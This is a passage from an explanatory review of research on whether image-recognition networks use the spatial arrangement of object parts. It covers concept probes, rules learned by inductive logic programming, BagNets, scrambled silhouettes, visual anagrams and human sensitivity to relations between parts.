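Even so, most of its warnings would be wrong in practice, because false boxes are rare. By the researchers' definition, they made up 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet's predictions and 1.6 per cent of Mask R-CNN's. About three in 10,000 of EfficientDet's boxes would therefore be false. If an alarm caught all three and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, only three of its roughly 103 warnings would be correct. The alarm the researchers tested also did badly on very small boxes, though it worked much better on larger ones.

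### Weak probes and debatable rules

The probes located body parts rather poorly. The table gives the overlap (IoU) between each probe's output, at its best threshold, and the labelled regions in the test photographs.

| Part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.340 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.310 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.150 |

Some of the mismatch comes from the labels. Nobody had outlined the body parts, so the researchers drew circles at marked joints and lines between them to approximate them, with a width of 5 per cent of the person's estimated height. Even a probe that traced an arm exactly would not fully match its label.

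With probes this weak, it is hard to tell whether a violation comes from an error by the detector. If the arm probe responds to a branch, the pixel breaks the rule even though the detector is right not to report a person. The pixel satisfies the rule if the probe misses a real arm, even when the detector also misses the person. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that biased examples, poor training or weak representations in the network can all produce wrong part regions, and that violations don't always correspond to errors.

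They also warn that the rules may contain human biases, for example about anatomy, and could lead to unfair guarantees of safety. The reverse rule, for instance, would count against a correct detection of someone whose limbs and face are hidden by a long cloak. The main rule has exceptions too, because dogs also have eyes and legs. If the eye probe responds to a dog, the rule requires the network to detect a person who isn't there.

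Later work found that similar probes also depend on what surrounds an object. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and tested probes on seven networks, including VGG16 and several transformers. On average, the IoU of the train probes was 32.5 per cent lower against machinery and 14.8 per cent higher against fields than against arbitrary backgrounds. For the person probes, no change exceeded 7 per cent. The concepts were whole objects, so the size of the effect for arms or ears is unknown.

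Even with perfect probes, a network could obey a rule without using it. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) studied networks that recognize traffic signs, with rules such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". In one experiment they added a small patch to each training picture, with a different colour for each kind of sign. A network can then identify the sign from the patch and ignore the sign's shape. If it never detects an octagon, the "if" part of the rule is always false, so the rule is satisfied in every picture. They report that networks can rely on such shortcuts and still show high compliance, and they don't use compliance as their main measure of success.

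Real octagonal signs nearly always carry the word "STOP", so a probe for octagons could succeed by detecting the word. To prevent this, Dankworth and colleagues trained their probes partly on generated signs that combined shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. Generated pictures of ears without heads could similarly keep an ear probe from detecting heads instead.

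### Finding a rule for scrambled faces

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) had a program look for a rule that matched a network's answers, instead of writing the rule themselves. They made each picture in their Picasso dataset by replacing the features of a face with a skin-like texture, then pasting in two eyes, a nose and a mouth cut from other photographs. The features were in their normal places in half of the pictures and mixed up in the other half.

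Both kinds of picture contain the same parts, so a network can't tell them apart by checking which parts are present. Rabold and colleagues used 18,002 Picasso pictures to retrain the later layers of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 (a variant of ResNet), which had all been trained on ImageNet. Each network then correctly classified more than 99 per cent of 1,998 new pictures.

The program used inductive logic programming, a method that learns if-then rules from examples and facts about them. Here the examples were 100 pictures, half of which the network had called faces. The facts came from probes for eyes, noses and mouths, and stated which parts each picture contained and which were above or to the left of others. The program, called Aleph, works roughly as follows:

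1. It picks one picture that the network called a face.
2. It writes the most specific rule that fits this picture, using all the facts it is allowed to consider.
3. It drops conditions to find a more general rule that covers many faces and few or no scrambled pictures.
4. It sets aside the faces that the rule covers and starts again with one of the rest.

Suppose in the first picture an eye is above the nose, the nose is above the mouth, and one eye is to the left of the other. Aleph might drop the condition about the two eyes if the other two were enough to exclude the scrambled pictures.

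The rule found for both VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 was that a picture is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth, and something else above the nose. The rule for AlexNet required a nose, a mouth, and a third part that is above both of them and to the left of the nose. The rules matched the network's output on 99.60 per cent of the 1,998 test pictures for VGG16, 99.75 per cent for ResNeXt-50 and 99.05 per cent for AlexNet.

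The probes were again fairly weak, with IoUs as low as 0.23. This mattered less than for the body-part rule, because Rabold and colleagues used only the centre of each detected part, and a rough location is enough to tell whether a nose is above a mouth.

### What 99 per cent agreement means

The rule for VGG16 leaves out one eye and identifies the other only as "something". This short rule is enough for this dataset. Two interchangeable eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in 12 different ways, and only the correct arrangement has the mouth below the nose and something above the nose. A test this narrow doesn't show whether the network would accept a face with one eye.

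The high agreement is also partly to be expected, because each network was right on more than 99 per cent of the pictures. A perfect description of a correct face would therefore agree with the network more than 99 per cent of the time, even if its writer had never seen the network. Only the pictures that the network got wrong can show whether a description fits the network or just fits faces, and each network got fewer than 20 wrong.

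A network could also give these answers without comparing the positions of the parts. The pasted features always occupy the same four places on the face, so the network could just check for a nose in the middle and a mouth at the bottom. AlexNet and VGG16 could learn this easily, because their retrained final layers have separate weights for different places in the image. Moving the whole face within the picture would help tell the two explanations apart, since "nose above mouth" would still be true but the nose and mouth would no longer be in their usual places.

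Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is artificial and that the chosen parts may not match the features the network relies on. Their experiment does show that these networks can learn to respond to the arrangement of parts when training requires it. ImageNet's labels don't require it, because ImageNet has no separate category for dogs whose eyes and snouts have been swapped.

### Rules built from the network's own filters

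Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, introduced CoReX, which builds rules from the network's own filters instead of parts chosen in advance. It first estimates how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to an answer. To do this, it starts with the score for the category and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs according to activation times weight:

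relevance passed to input i = (aᵢwᵢ / sum of all aw) × relevance of the unit.

For example, if two filters contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. CoReX discards filters with little relevance and outlines the regions of the picture where each remaining filter mattered. It then gives Aleph the spatial relations between these regions. People can name the filters afterwards by looking at examples.

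Finzel and colleagues chose pairs of categories that were likely to share parts but arrange them differently, such as teapots and vases. One typical rule is that an object is a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle. The researchers point out that this holds only for teapots that face right. The rule therefore depends as much on how a teapot was photographed as on how it is built.

CoReX also produced rules for a VGG16 trained on Picasso faces. The rules matched the network's classifications on 98.6 per cent of sampled training pictures and 99.8 per cent of sampled test pictures. Rabold and colleagues had found one rule that covered nearly all faces, but CoReX needed many. Its three broadest rules covered 44, 43 and 40 of the 257 training pictures that the network called faces, and 62, 52 and 40 of the 250 in the test sample. The need for many rules would make sense if each filter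 responded only to certain kinds of nose or eye.

Part of the high agreement may come from memorization. When Aleph finds no general rule for a picture, it can store that picture as a separate case, and the researchers measured agreement on the same pictures it had learned from. Popper, a different rule learner, reached only 85 to 89 per cent agreement on the Picasso faces, so how well the rules match the network depends partly on which program learns them.

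CoReX tests more than agreement by changing the network. Finzel and colleagues first set the low-relevance filters to zero, then also zeroed the filters that appeared in the rules. The table gives the network's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Pictures | Filters in the rules | F1, low-relevance filters removed | F1, rule filters removed too |
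|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces, training | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Picasso faces, test | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women and men, training | 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Women and men, test | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots and vases | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue, test | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The Picasso network clearly depends on the filters in its rules. The other networks lose little or nothing when theirs are removed, so they must have other filters that can do the same work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it is between the rule filters and filters already known to matter little. Removing 44 other relevant filters would show whether those in the rules are special.

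This test does not show that relations matter beyond the parts. Setting a filter to zero removes its signal everywhere, so the network can no longer use it to tell whether the part is present or where it is. CoReX can also forbid a particular relation, but this changes only the learned rules, not the network. For Picasso faces, the dataset is better evidence that arrangement matters. For cancerous tissue, one rule covered 197 of the 250 positive training pictures and required only that a certain filter be relevant, wherever it responded.

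In one experiment, a rule for telling women from men relied on an artefact at the border of the picture. When the researchers banned the relation this rule used, Aleph found other rules that matched the network just as well, except on one unusual picture. If several sets of rules fit the same answers, a good fit can't show which of them, if any, the network follows.

Finzel and colleagues also asked four bird specialists to rank explanations of how a network had told similar species apart. The specialists preferred highlighted images combined with written rules to either alone, though they agreed with each other much more about sparrows than blackbirds. Their preference is evidence that the explanations are useful to people, but an explanation can be useful even if the network doesn't work the way it describes.

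### Rule learners since 2025

Newer systems make it easier to learn rules from images, but they do not settle whether networks use the positions of parts. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes a system that learns logical rules from images without labels for the objects in them. The experiments include Kandinsky patterns, abstract arrangements of coloured shapes, but the paper leaves rules with spatial information to future work. *HyDI* (2026) combines a neural network with inductive logic programming to assign several labels at once, and automatically links its rules to visual explanations.

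Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) come closer to testing parts in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*. For each photograph, they looked for small sets of regions that were enough for a ResNet-50 to recognize the object, meaning that the network kept at least 90 per cent of its original score for the category when everything else was blurred. They then named the regions by matching them to similar photographs with labelled parts, which gave the right part about 84 per cent of the time. For example, they might find that a bird's head, wing and beak are enough.

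This is better evidence than agreement in output, because the researchers changed the image and measured the effect. It concerns whether parts are present, though a blurred background can still carry some information. The same list of parts may also be enough for several categories. Rathore and Tadepalli caution that their explanations are not substitutes for the network.

They also turned the lists into rules about position, such as "head above body". These rules covered more photographs than the lists did for birds and cars, but not for ImageNet. In one of their illustrations, "head and body" covers 19 per cent of images and "head above body" covers 54 per cent. The rule covers more, even though it is stricter about position, because each list counts only photographs in which exactly those parts were sufficient, while "head above body" also counts photographs in which the sufficient set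 includes a tail or a wing.

The wider coverage is not evidence that ResNet-50 uses position. Rathore and Tadepalli read the positions off the photographs and did not move any parts. A perched bird's head is nearly always above its body, so the rule would cover many photographs even if the network did not use the head's position.

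## Does a network notice when an object's parts are rearranged?

Researchers test whether a network uses the position of an object's parts, such as a bird's head, by moving them. When the parts of familiar objects are rearranged, standard ConvNets trained on ImageNet often give the same answer as before, while people struggle. These networks might be unable to use arrangement, able to use it but not need it for ImageNet, or use it too weakly to change most answers. The experiments rule out the first explanation for ConvNets in general and support a mixture of the other two.

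### Recognizing objects from loose patches

A network could name objects without comparing distant parts, by adding up evidence from small patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that work this way and called them BagNets. They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field. Each unit in the last convolutional layer then covers a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture of 224 by 224. The network scores every patch for every category and averages the results:

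score for "dog" = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sᵢ is the evidence for a dog in patch i. Changing the order of the patches leaves the average the same.

BagNets did surprisingly well. With 17-pixel patches, they ranked the correct label in their top five for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, they did so for 87.6 per cent. Some of the most useful patches showed part of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, but others didn't show the object at all. For example, the BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, by fingers against a greenish background.

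A BagNet can detect how parts are arranged within a single patch. If a dog is small in the picture, a 33-pixel patch can contain both an eye and the snout, and the network can have a filter that responds only when the eye is above the snout. But a BagNet can't relate two parts that never fall within the same patch.

BagNet's accuracy shows that ImageNet can be largely solved without using the long-range arrangement of parts. To investigate whether ordinary networks solve it that way, Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16 and other networks. The 33-pixel BagNet's category scores had a correlation of 0.88 with VGG-16's, compared with 0.70 for the 9-pixel version. As with the rules for Picasso faces, high agreement is fairly weak evidence that the networks work the same way, because both are usually right and would often agree anyway.

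A masking test is more informative. If a network simply adds up evidence, hiding two distant patches together should lower the score by the sum of the drops from hiding each alone. Suppose hiding a bicycle's wheel lowers the score by 2 points and hiding its saddle lowers it by 1. Hiding both would lower an additive network's score by 3 points. If a network instead relies on seeing the wheel and saddle together, its score might fall by only 2, because the saddle is already useless once the wheel is hidden. An additive network would also give five loose wheels a higher bicycle score than a real bicycle.

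Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each picture, in squares spaced well apart, and compared the effect of masking all the squares at once with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interactions and were less sensitive to the loss of small patches. When the 100 small squares that mattered most to the 17-pixel BagNet were hidden, about an eighth of the picture in total, VGG-16 gave its top category an average probability of 0.15, compared with 0.37 for ResNet-152.

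Another test used an algorithm that turns a photograph into a texture, keeping the overall statistics of a network's features but not their locations. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people find many of these pictures hard to recognize. The algorithm matches hidden-layer activations, so the test may be biased in VGG-16's favor. The algorithm also fails for ResNets and DenseNets, and nobody fully understands why. The resemblance to a bag of patches is therefore best established for VGG-16, a network from 2014.

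### Scrambled camels and saw-toothed violins

Psychologists approached the question with silhouettes, which show an object's outline but not its surface texture. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) argued in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks become sensitive to shape as they learn to name objects in ordinary photographs. Their networks named about 40 per cent of silhouettes correctly. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) got a similar result in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five guesses for 20 of 40 silhouettes, and AlexNet for 15.

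The mistakes led Baker and colleagues to suspect that the networks relied on short stretches of contour, such as a straight edge or a tight curve, and made little use of how these fitted together into a whole shape. For example, a bear silhouette drawn mostly with straight lines got labels such as "warplane" and "studio couch".

Researchers tested this on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognized: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged each object's parts while keeping most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge. Ten people saw each version, mixed with ordinary silhouettes, for one second per picture and wrote down what they had seen.

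| Silhouette | VGG-19, right label in top five | People, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Saw-toothed edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

VGG-19 misclassified only one of the rearranged objects, the shirt, and its answer of "sweatshirt" was close. It often labeled the saw-toothed objects as curly-coated dogs such as poodles, presumably because of their jagged outlines.

The contrast is striking, but it rests on six objects, and the two tasks were different. The network had to give five labels from its list of 1,000, while people could write anything. Someone who recognized the pieces of a violin might still not call the result a violin, and one participant reported pieces of a broken guitar. With unlimited time, eight of the ten people named the scrambled violin correctly. Some of the human "errors" may therefore come from people noticing that the parts were in the wrong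 places, which a test of arrangement should detect, rather than from failing to recognize the object.

Rearranging the parts also had some effect on VGG-19. On average, it gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability for the original silhouettes as for the rearranged ones. The drop might come from the new arrangement or from contours that changed where the pieces were cut and joined.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped each lower half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. A bear facing left would have its hind legs under its head. This preserves nearly all of the outline but breaks the relation between its upper and lower halves. According to York University, where Elder works, these "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks. Changing the networks'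 training and architecture to make them more like the brain did not fix this.

This supports the earlier result with a more uniform change than rearranging six objects by hand. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out weaknesses in this test. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, so a frog seen from above would barely test the network. A black silhouette can also hide subtler differences in layout.

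### Why the answer may stay the same

The arrangement of a camel's parts may affect a network even if the network still names a scrambled camel correctly. Baker and colleagues call a version of this the latency problem, in which a network may capture shape but other cues may overshadow it when the network chooses a label.

For example, suppose the pieces of a camel add 4 points to the score for "camel", their normal arrangement adds 1 more, and the next-best category scores 3.

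| Picture | Camel | Next best | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal camel | 5 | 3 | camel |
| Scrambled camel | 4 | 3 | camel |

If only these two categories have a real chance, converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives the camel 88 per cent before scrambling and 73 per cent after. The label is "camel" both times, so a test that records only the label would show no sensitivity to arrangement, even though arrangement supplies a fifth of the camel's score.

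One way around this is to train networks with and without access to the arrangement and compare how well they do. The other is to make pictures in which the pieces give equal evidence for two categories, so that even a small contribution from arrangement can decide the network's answer.

### Shuffling features inside the network

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, took the first route. They moved features inside the network rather than cutting up the picture, because cutting creates sharp new edges and damages the parts. They trained ConvNets whose last convolutional units had receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels. They froze each network and fed its feature maps into a second ConvNet, which could combine features across the whole picture. If the layout of the features is useful,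 and the second network can learn it, adding that network should improve accuracy.

The experiments used three collections of pictures: black-and-white sketches of 125 kinds of object, colour photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. Adding the second network helped a lot with sketches when the first network had small receptive fields. It helped only a little with the two collections of photographs.

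Two control experiments show that the improvement depended at least partly on the spatial arrangement of features. With only one-by-one filters, the second network was just as deep but couldn't combine neighbouring positions, and accuracy rose only slightly. Farahat and colleagues also kept the larger filters but applied the same shuffle of feature-map positions to every picture, during both training and testing. The improvement then shrank for sketches made from the smallest features and disappeared for the photographs.

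A fixed shuffle is hard for a ConvNet to undo because the network applies the same weights everywhere. If a snout is always two cells below an eye, one filter can detect the pair wherever the dog is. After the shuffle, the snout may be far to the left of the eye if the dog was near the top of the picture, or just above the eye if the dog was near the bottom, so no single filter can detect the pair in every case.

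They also trained second networks on intact feature maps and shuffled the maps only during testing. Accuracy fell sharply for sketches, less for ImageNet, and least for the animal photographs. Part of this fall could have occurred because the shuffled maps were unlike any the networks had been trained on. But exchanging features only between neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, which suggests that the longer-range layout mattered.

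The effect also varied widely between categories within ImageNet, so a single answer about whether the network uses arrangement would hide large differences. For each category that the network recognized reliably, Farahat and colleagues divided its score after shuffling by its score before. With 11-pixel features, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that shuffling made no difference. Zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, which have distinctive surface patterns, were among the least affected. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. In the collection of animal photographs, the ratio never fell below 0.61.

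Even for sketches, receptive fields larger than 47 by 47 pixels, about 4 per cent of the picture, brought little further improvement in the first network. Farahat and colleagues conclude that ConvNets use spatial relations to build features of intermediate size, but they found no evidence that the networks also represent the shape of the whole object.

A second test supported the same conclusion. The researchers kept cropping each picture until the network could not recognize the object in any smaller crop. Networks with larger receptive fields needed less of the picture, although one might expect them to need more. They could identify a zebra from its face or its stripes, for example. A larger receptive field allows a more specific feature, and one specific feature can be enough to identify an object. Features that cover a whole animal would be even more specific, but few photographs would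 match them, so training on labels may favour features of intermediate size.

Whether a network can detect how the parts of a head are arranged depends partly on how close the camera was. If a dog's head is 45 pixels wide, a feature covering a medium-sized area of the image can include the ears, eyes and snout in their places. In a close-up portrait, the ear and snout might be 100 pixels apart, and the same network might treat them as separate pieces of evidence, although people would probably consider the two heads equally well put together.

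### Two animals from the same sixteen squares

Doshi and colleagues used the second approach, making pairs of pictures from the same pieces. In one pair, sixteen square pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. They called these pictures visual anagrams and made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, including bears, cats, frogs and turtles.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in small steps to match a description. To make an anagram, the program estimates at each step what noise to remove to get a wolf with the squares in one order, and an elephant with the squares in the other. It then rearranges the second estimate to match the first order and combines the two. After many steps, the same squares form either animal, depending on their order. Every animal has the same black paint texture on a grey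 background, so fur and skin are little help in telling them apart.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network names both animals correctly. A network that responded only to the contents of the squares would score 0, because it would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair and get at least one wrong. Guessing at random among the nine animals would get both right about 1.2 per cent of the time (1/9 × 1/9).

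Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks without any further training on anagrams. Some of the scores were:

| Network | Type and training | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | ConvNet, labels | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ConvNet, labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ConvNet, labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer, labels | 17 | 23.6% |
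| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer, images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer, captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | transformer, captions | 56 | 77.8% |

People saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose among nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score.

ResNet-50 performs far below people but well above chance. For each of the 12 pairs it got right, it must have responded differently to two arrangements of the same squares. This is consistent with arrangement contributing something to its scores, though usually too little to determine the answer.

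Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't predict these results well. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels and the SigLIP model of the same size get 76.4 and 75.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs right with their first answer, but the first solves 17 anagrams and the second 56. Training on pictures with altered textures makes networks choose shape over texture more often, but it had little or no effect on their anagram scores. Researchers usually measure this preference with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which people nearly always classify by shape and a ResNet-50 usually classifies by texture. A network can learn to ignore the skin and use the cat's outline without getting better at relating the parts of the outline to each other.

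A network could solve anagrams by examining the joins, where two squares may form a wolf's eye that neither contains alone. Doshi and colleagues argue that the BagNets' very low scores rule this out, since BagNets are good at local detail. That holds for small details, but the squares are 64 pixels wide and the largest BagNet patch is 33 pixels. A ResNet-50 could therefore still use a feature that spans a join and is too large for any BagNet, such as the medium-sized features that Farahat and colleagues found.

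The original set had only 72 pairs, but the networks' scores on it correlated at 0.99 with their scores on a later set of 1,440. A bigger limitation for studying part relations is that the squares don't correspond to parts, so one might contain half an ear and some background. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the score concerns the layout of whole objects and doesn't directly test how objects are composed of parts. A network could score well without any separate signal for ears, or score badly even though it relates the ear to the eye inside a single square.

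### Pieces or animals?

Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activations for pairs of pictures. The pictures in a pair had only their squares in common, only the animal they showed, or neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same squares had the most similar activations. Beyond the middle of the network, showing the same animal began to make the activations more similar. By the final layers, pictures of the same animal had the most similar activations, and sharing squares made no difference.

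ResNet-50 never made this switch. Even in its last layers, activations were more similar for a wolf and an elephant made from the same squares than for two wolves made from different squares. Across all 86 networks, those with higher anagram scores tended to be influenced less by shared squares at the last layer (correlation −0.70) and more by the animal (0.80).

Transformers allow a more direct experiment, because their patches exchange information only through a mechanism called attention, which researchers can restrict. Doshi and colleagues restricted one layer of DINOv2 at a time so that each patch received information only from patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this greatly reduced the anagram score. Allowing only information from farther away had little or no effect. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches, consistent with its lower score.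 DINOv2's answers therefore depend on comparing distant places in the image, which means it uses information about layout as well as containing it.

### Why some transformers do better

Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to the tasks the networks are trained on. DINOv2 is trained by making one network's output for a small crop match another network's output for a much larger view. If the crop shows only a dog's ear, the first network has to produce something close to the output for the whole dog, so it helps to learn what ears belong to. Models trained on captions have to match an image to a description of the whole scene. Networks trained only to fill in missing pixels do not seem to get the same benefit, perhaps because nearby pixels usually provide enough information to do so.

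This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the SigLIP and ViT-B/16 models in the table differ in training data as well as objective. The caption-trained models and DINOv2 versions in the study were all transformers, so the results don't show how a ConvNet trained in the same way would do.

The way a transformer records position also has a large effect. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each place in the picture, and it solved 17 of the 72 anagrams. Versions that encode the position of patches relative to each other, using a method called rotary embedding, solved 37. Both kinds learned from labels, so training on labels doesn't necessarily make a network ignore layout.

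In *When Models See Wholes*, the same group (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) separated the part of a network's activations that records where a patch is from the part that records what it shows. In networks with high anagram scores, the position information keeps its geometry into the deeper layers, while the content information changes as it takes in context from distant patches. For example, a network might first represent a grey curve as just a curve, and later as an elephant's ear because there is a trunk beside it, while still representing its position. When the researchers removed the influence of context in the middle layers, the anagram score collapsed.

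If this account is right, a network needs both context and position. With context alone, it could detect that an ear and a trunk are both present, but not whether they are in the right places. It would also need context to identify the parts, because they are ambiguous on their own. The group's evidence for the middle layers comes from restricting attention in transformers, which can't be done in an ordinary ConvNet because it has no attention.

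### Unable, or just not required to?

ConvNets can use the arrangement of an object's parts. Farahat and colleagues' networks used it for sketches, and networks retrained on the Picasso faces learned to tell normal faces from scrambled ones. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports a similar sensitivity in networks trained on faces. It also suggests that the task matters, because the placement of the eyes and mouth helps to tell one person from another, while the relative positions of the windows tell you little about whether a building is a house.

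There is better evidence that classifying ImageNet images doesn't require much information about how parts are arranged. BagNets reach high accuracy without relating distant parts, and many animals can be identified by a coat or a face alone. But a network may learn more than its task requires, so the BagNets' success can't show that a ResNet-50 has learned nothing about layout. The ResNet-50 solved 12 anagrams, which suggests that it has learned some information about layout.

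Standard ConvNets seem to make partial use of how an object's parts are arranged, and how much they use it depends on the category, the distance between parts and the depth of the network. Partial use explains how Kubilius and colleagues could find sensitivity to shape while Baker and colleagues found almost none. A silhouette contains local curves as well as a global shape, so a network can do moderately well on silhouettes by using the curves alone. Jarvers and Neumann review many such conflicting results in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*.

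More training data may help with related abilities. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested whether models could recognize objects from broken outlines, which requires joining fragments rather than noticing that parts have moved. With 35 per cent of the fragments left, people were still right half the time, while most models were barely above chance. Larger models trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was almost indistinguishable from people. So the failures of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are poor evidence about current systems.

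## Does a network separate the kinds of part relation that people separate?

Scrambling an image of a camel moves its parts a long way and breaks many relations at once. Smaller changes give a finer test, because people readily notice when one part moves from above another to beside it, but more often overlook an equal shift that leaves it above. In standard ConvNets tested on simple line shapes, both changes have about equally large effects. Newer networks did not show the human pattern either, in tests published in 2026. Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial shapes, so it is weaker evidence about natural objects such as dogs' heads.

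### Moving a part with and without changing the relation

Suppose an ear is 12 pixels above an eye in a drawing. If it moves down 8 pixels, it is still above the eye. If it moves down another 8, it is 4 pixels below. The two moves are the same length, but only the second changes the category of the relation, from "above" to "below". Psychologists call a move that keeps all such relations the same a coordinate change, and a move that alters one a relational change.

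In *Categorical relations in shape perception* (1996), Hummel and Stankiewicz used this distinction to test two theories of how people perceive shape. In one, people store an object as a set of parts with categorical relations between them, such as "above". In the other, they store views, which record the coordinates of each feature. If people store relations, they should confuse an object with a variant whose parts have shifted but kept their relations, whereas if they store coordinates, they should confuse it with whichever variant has its parts closest to their original places.

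In five experiments, people learned a set of target objects and then had to tell them apart from variants. They were consistently more likely to confuse objects with similar relations than objects with similar coordinates. This was true of flat and three-dimensional objects, regardless of the reference frame used for the coordinates. The effect persisted when people could look as long as they wished and when they were explicitly trained to distinguish the targets from the variants, so haste and inexperience are unlikely to explain it.

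*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) shows an example of the shapes that researchers later gave to networks. Each shape consists of a few connected lines. In the relational variant, one line has moved from above the line it touches to below it, or the reverse. In the coordinate variant, two lines have moved, but all the categorical relations between lines are the same. People mistake the coordinate variant for the original more often than they mistake the relational variant for it. A system that only compared pixels might well rate the coordinate variant as less similar to the original, because more of its lines have moved.

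### What would count as human-like

An ImageNet network can't name these figures, because none of its categories fits them. Researchers therefore compare the network's internal activations for the original shape with its activations for each variant. A common measure is cosine similarity,

similarity = (z · y) / (|z| |y|),

where z and y are the lists of activations for the two pictures and the bars stand for the length of each list as a vector. Here are invented values for three networks:

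| Network | Original and coordinate variant | Original and relational variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 |

Only network A has the human pattern, in which the relational variant is further from the original than the other variant is. Network B responds to both changes but doesn't distinguish between them, and network C has the pattern one might expect from comparing pixels.

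How much a difference in similarity matters depends on the range of similarities the network produces. Thin lines on a blank background may all produce similar activations. If even unrelated figures have a similarity of 0.97, the gap between 0.98 and 0.99 is a third of the usable range, which runs from 0.97 to 1.

### Learning to name objects is not enough

One hypothesis is that people are so sensitive to relations because relations are especially good clues to what an object is, so anyone who learns to name objects comes to rely on them. If that is right, networks that learn to classify objects should become sensitive to relations too. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, using ConvNets trained to classify large sets of objects.

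According to Biscione and colleagues' summary of the result, two standard ConvNets treated the relational and coordinate variants as equally similar to the original, as network B does in the table.

Malhotra and colleagues then controlled the changes to the shapes more precisely. The number of relational changes best predicted people's responses, while the networks were equally sensitive to all changes. Suppose the lines in two variants of a figure have moved the same total distance, but the first variant has three altered relations and the second has none. People should find the first much easier to tell from the original, while the networks' activations should differ from the original by about the same amount in both cases.

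The networks respond as a stencil would if each figure were scored by how much of it fell inside the cut-out. Under that rule, a line that moves outside the cut-out lowers the score by the same amount whether or not it has crossed its neighbour.

Malhotra and colleagues also trained networks in an environment where relations were the only reliable clue to the category, but this did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. They tried this because ImageNet's labels seldom depend on whether one part is above another, which could explain why networks trained on it are insensitive to relations.

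That result need not conflict with the Picasso faces, which networks learned to tell from scrambled ones almost perfectly. A network can learn the particular layout that its labels require, such as a nose above a mouth, and still treat other changes of relation like any other shift. People seem to apply the distinction even to shapes they have just seen for the first time.

Malhotra and colleagues argue that the difference arises because people use an image to infer the object that produced it, so they interpret a relational change as a change to that object. For example, a dog that pricks up its ears, shifting them slightly, is still the same dog, but an ear under the jaw would suggest a different animal. A network trained to classify pictures needs only features that separate them by label.

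The experiments are good evidence that learning to classify objects doesn't by itself produce the human pattern, but weaker evidence for this explanation, because people differ from the networks in many other ways. For example, people handle objects and watch them move, and either experience might make relations more important to them.

### Same, inside and more

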